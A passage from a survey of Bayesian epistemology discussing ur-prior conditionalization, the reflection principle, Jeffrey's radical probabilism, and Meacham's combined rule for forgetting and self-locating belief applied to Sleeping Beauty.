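The accuracy argument for conditionalization is hard to extend to ur-priors. In *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, Das (2018) argues that any such argument must assume that a believer may be certain, before she has any empirical evidence, that her evidence will always be true and that she will always know by introspection exactly what it is. Externalists about evidence, who say that the woman deceived by a demon can't tell what her evidence is, reject this assumption. Das thinks the prospects for an accuracy argument are bleak even for people who reject externalism.

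What counts as evidence matters here because ur-priors are attractive mainly for believers with imperfect access to their own past and present. Someone who forgets may be unable to tell what to conditionalize on if only his genuine memories count as evidence, but if all his apparent memories count, some of his evidence may be false.

Huttegger doubts that cases like the café involve genuine learning, because, as Bernhard Salow argues, people in such cases could deliberately bias their own inquiries. If the woman's credence will be 1 when it is her friend and 1/2 when it is a stranger, her expected future credence is 0.75, although her present credence is 0.5. Someone who wanted to believe that her friend was coming could make herself more likely to believe it just by watching the door. Huttegger admits that this isn't decisive, since an externalist can accept the result and attribute it to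 the woman's poor access to her evidence. The difference between her present and expected credence does explain why the bookmaker could profit from her.

### Changes that are not conditioning

Jeffrey drew a different lesson from examples like the gambler and the clouded sky. On the view he called radical probabilism, experience can change a person's credences directly without making her certain of anything, and no proposition need express what she has learned. Conditionalization is then only one rational way to learn. Lewis thought that it was the right way for an ideal believer and that Jeffrey's advice was for fallible people. Huttegger's theorem brings the two views closer, because anyone whose possible changes in credence pass his test has an ideal counterpart who makes the same changes by conditionalizing.

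If there is no proposition to examine, we need another way to tell learning from arbitrary changes in belief. Jeffrey, Skyrms and Huttegger use the reflection principle. Huttegger argues that the principle follows from any of three plausible requirements: that the believer expects learning to make her more accurate, that she expects it to improve her decisions, or that it doesn't expose her to a sure loss. Abram Demski's essay *Radical Probabilism* (2020) defends the view for reasoners with limited computing power and treats logical induction as an example of it, since a logical inductor can change its prices just by calculating for longer.

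Radical probabilism suits Einstein's calculation well. He could become more confident of general relativity as he worked without having a credence in the sentence "the theory entails the advance", as Garber's account requires. It is less helpful with the other problems:

- **Forgetting.** Without complete certainty, nothing in the view prevents the diner from going from 0.99 to 0.1. But he has to exempt expected forgetting from reflection, and the view then places no limit on how his credences change.
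- **Self-location.** It allows the woman watching the clock to give up "it is 6:00", but she too violates reflection. She needs something like the shifting rule to work out which of her later beliefs to compare with her present ones.
- **New hypotheses.** Jeffrey's formula is no more help here than conditionalization. The wider view allows Jan's friend to adopt any coherent credences over her new list, but reflection can't guide her credence in "leftist" before she has thought of leftists.

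Radical probabilism therefore works best as a view about what is permissible. It implies that not every departure from conditionalization is a mistake, but it rarely specifies what credence a believer should adopt.

### Two problems at once

Meacham recommends solving the problems separately before combining the solutions. He thinks discussions of self-locating belief have often mixed in other questions, such as who counts as the same believer at a later time, and what someone should do if she doesn't know her earlier credences. Another question is what to believe if two people fuse into one. If conditionalization would have given one person a credence of 1/3 and the other a credence of 1/2, Meacham suggests the new person's credence should lie between the two.

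For people who don't know their earlier credences, he considers a substitute for conditionalization. The believer lists the credences she might have had, works out what each would become given her present evidence, and averages the results:

Cr_new(A) = the sum, over each possible earlier p, of Cr_new(my earlier credences were p) × p(A | E)

If she knows what her earlier credences were, this rule is ordinary conditionalization. In Shangri-La, it doesn't determine her credence in heads. A traveller who came by the mountains would have been certain of heads, and one who came by the sea certain of tails, so the rule requires only that her credence in heads equal her credence that she came by the mountains. To get 1/2, she needs another principle, such as that her credence should match the known chance of heads.

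Sleeping Beauty combines this problem with the problem of updating beliefs about the time. When she wakes, she doesn't know whether her previous credences were Sunday's or, if it is Tuesday, Monday's. Meacham proposes starting with a version in which she forgets nothing. If the coin lands heads, nothing happens to her, and if it lands tails, she splits into two people whose evidence is the same as it would have been after heads. One rule he considers divides the credence in each world among her successors there, which gives 1/2 to heads and 1/4 to being each of the two people after tails.

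We can then put the solutions together for the original story. Let m be her credence, on waking, that it is Monday. If it is, her previous credences were Sunday's, and the shifting rule gives heads 1/2. If it is Tuesday, they were Monday's, and the rule gives heads 0, because after heads she would next have woken on Wednesday with the experiment over. Averaging the two as Meacham suggests gives

Cr(heads) = m × 1/2 + (1 − m) × 0 = m/2

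Her credence in "Monday and tails" is also m/2, so she gives the two Monday possibilities equal credence, as Elga argued she should. This excludes Lewis's answer, on which m is 3/4 but her credence in heads is 1/2. The combined rule doesn't determine m. If she also treats the two tails possibilities as equally likely, m is 2/3 and her credence in heads is 1/3. If she wakes up certain that it is Monday, as steadfast halfers recommend, her credence in heads is 1/2.
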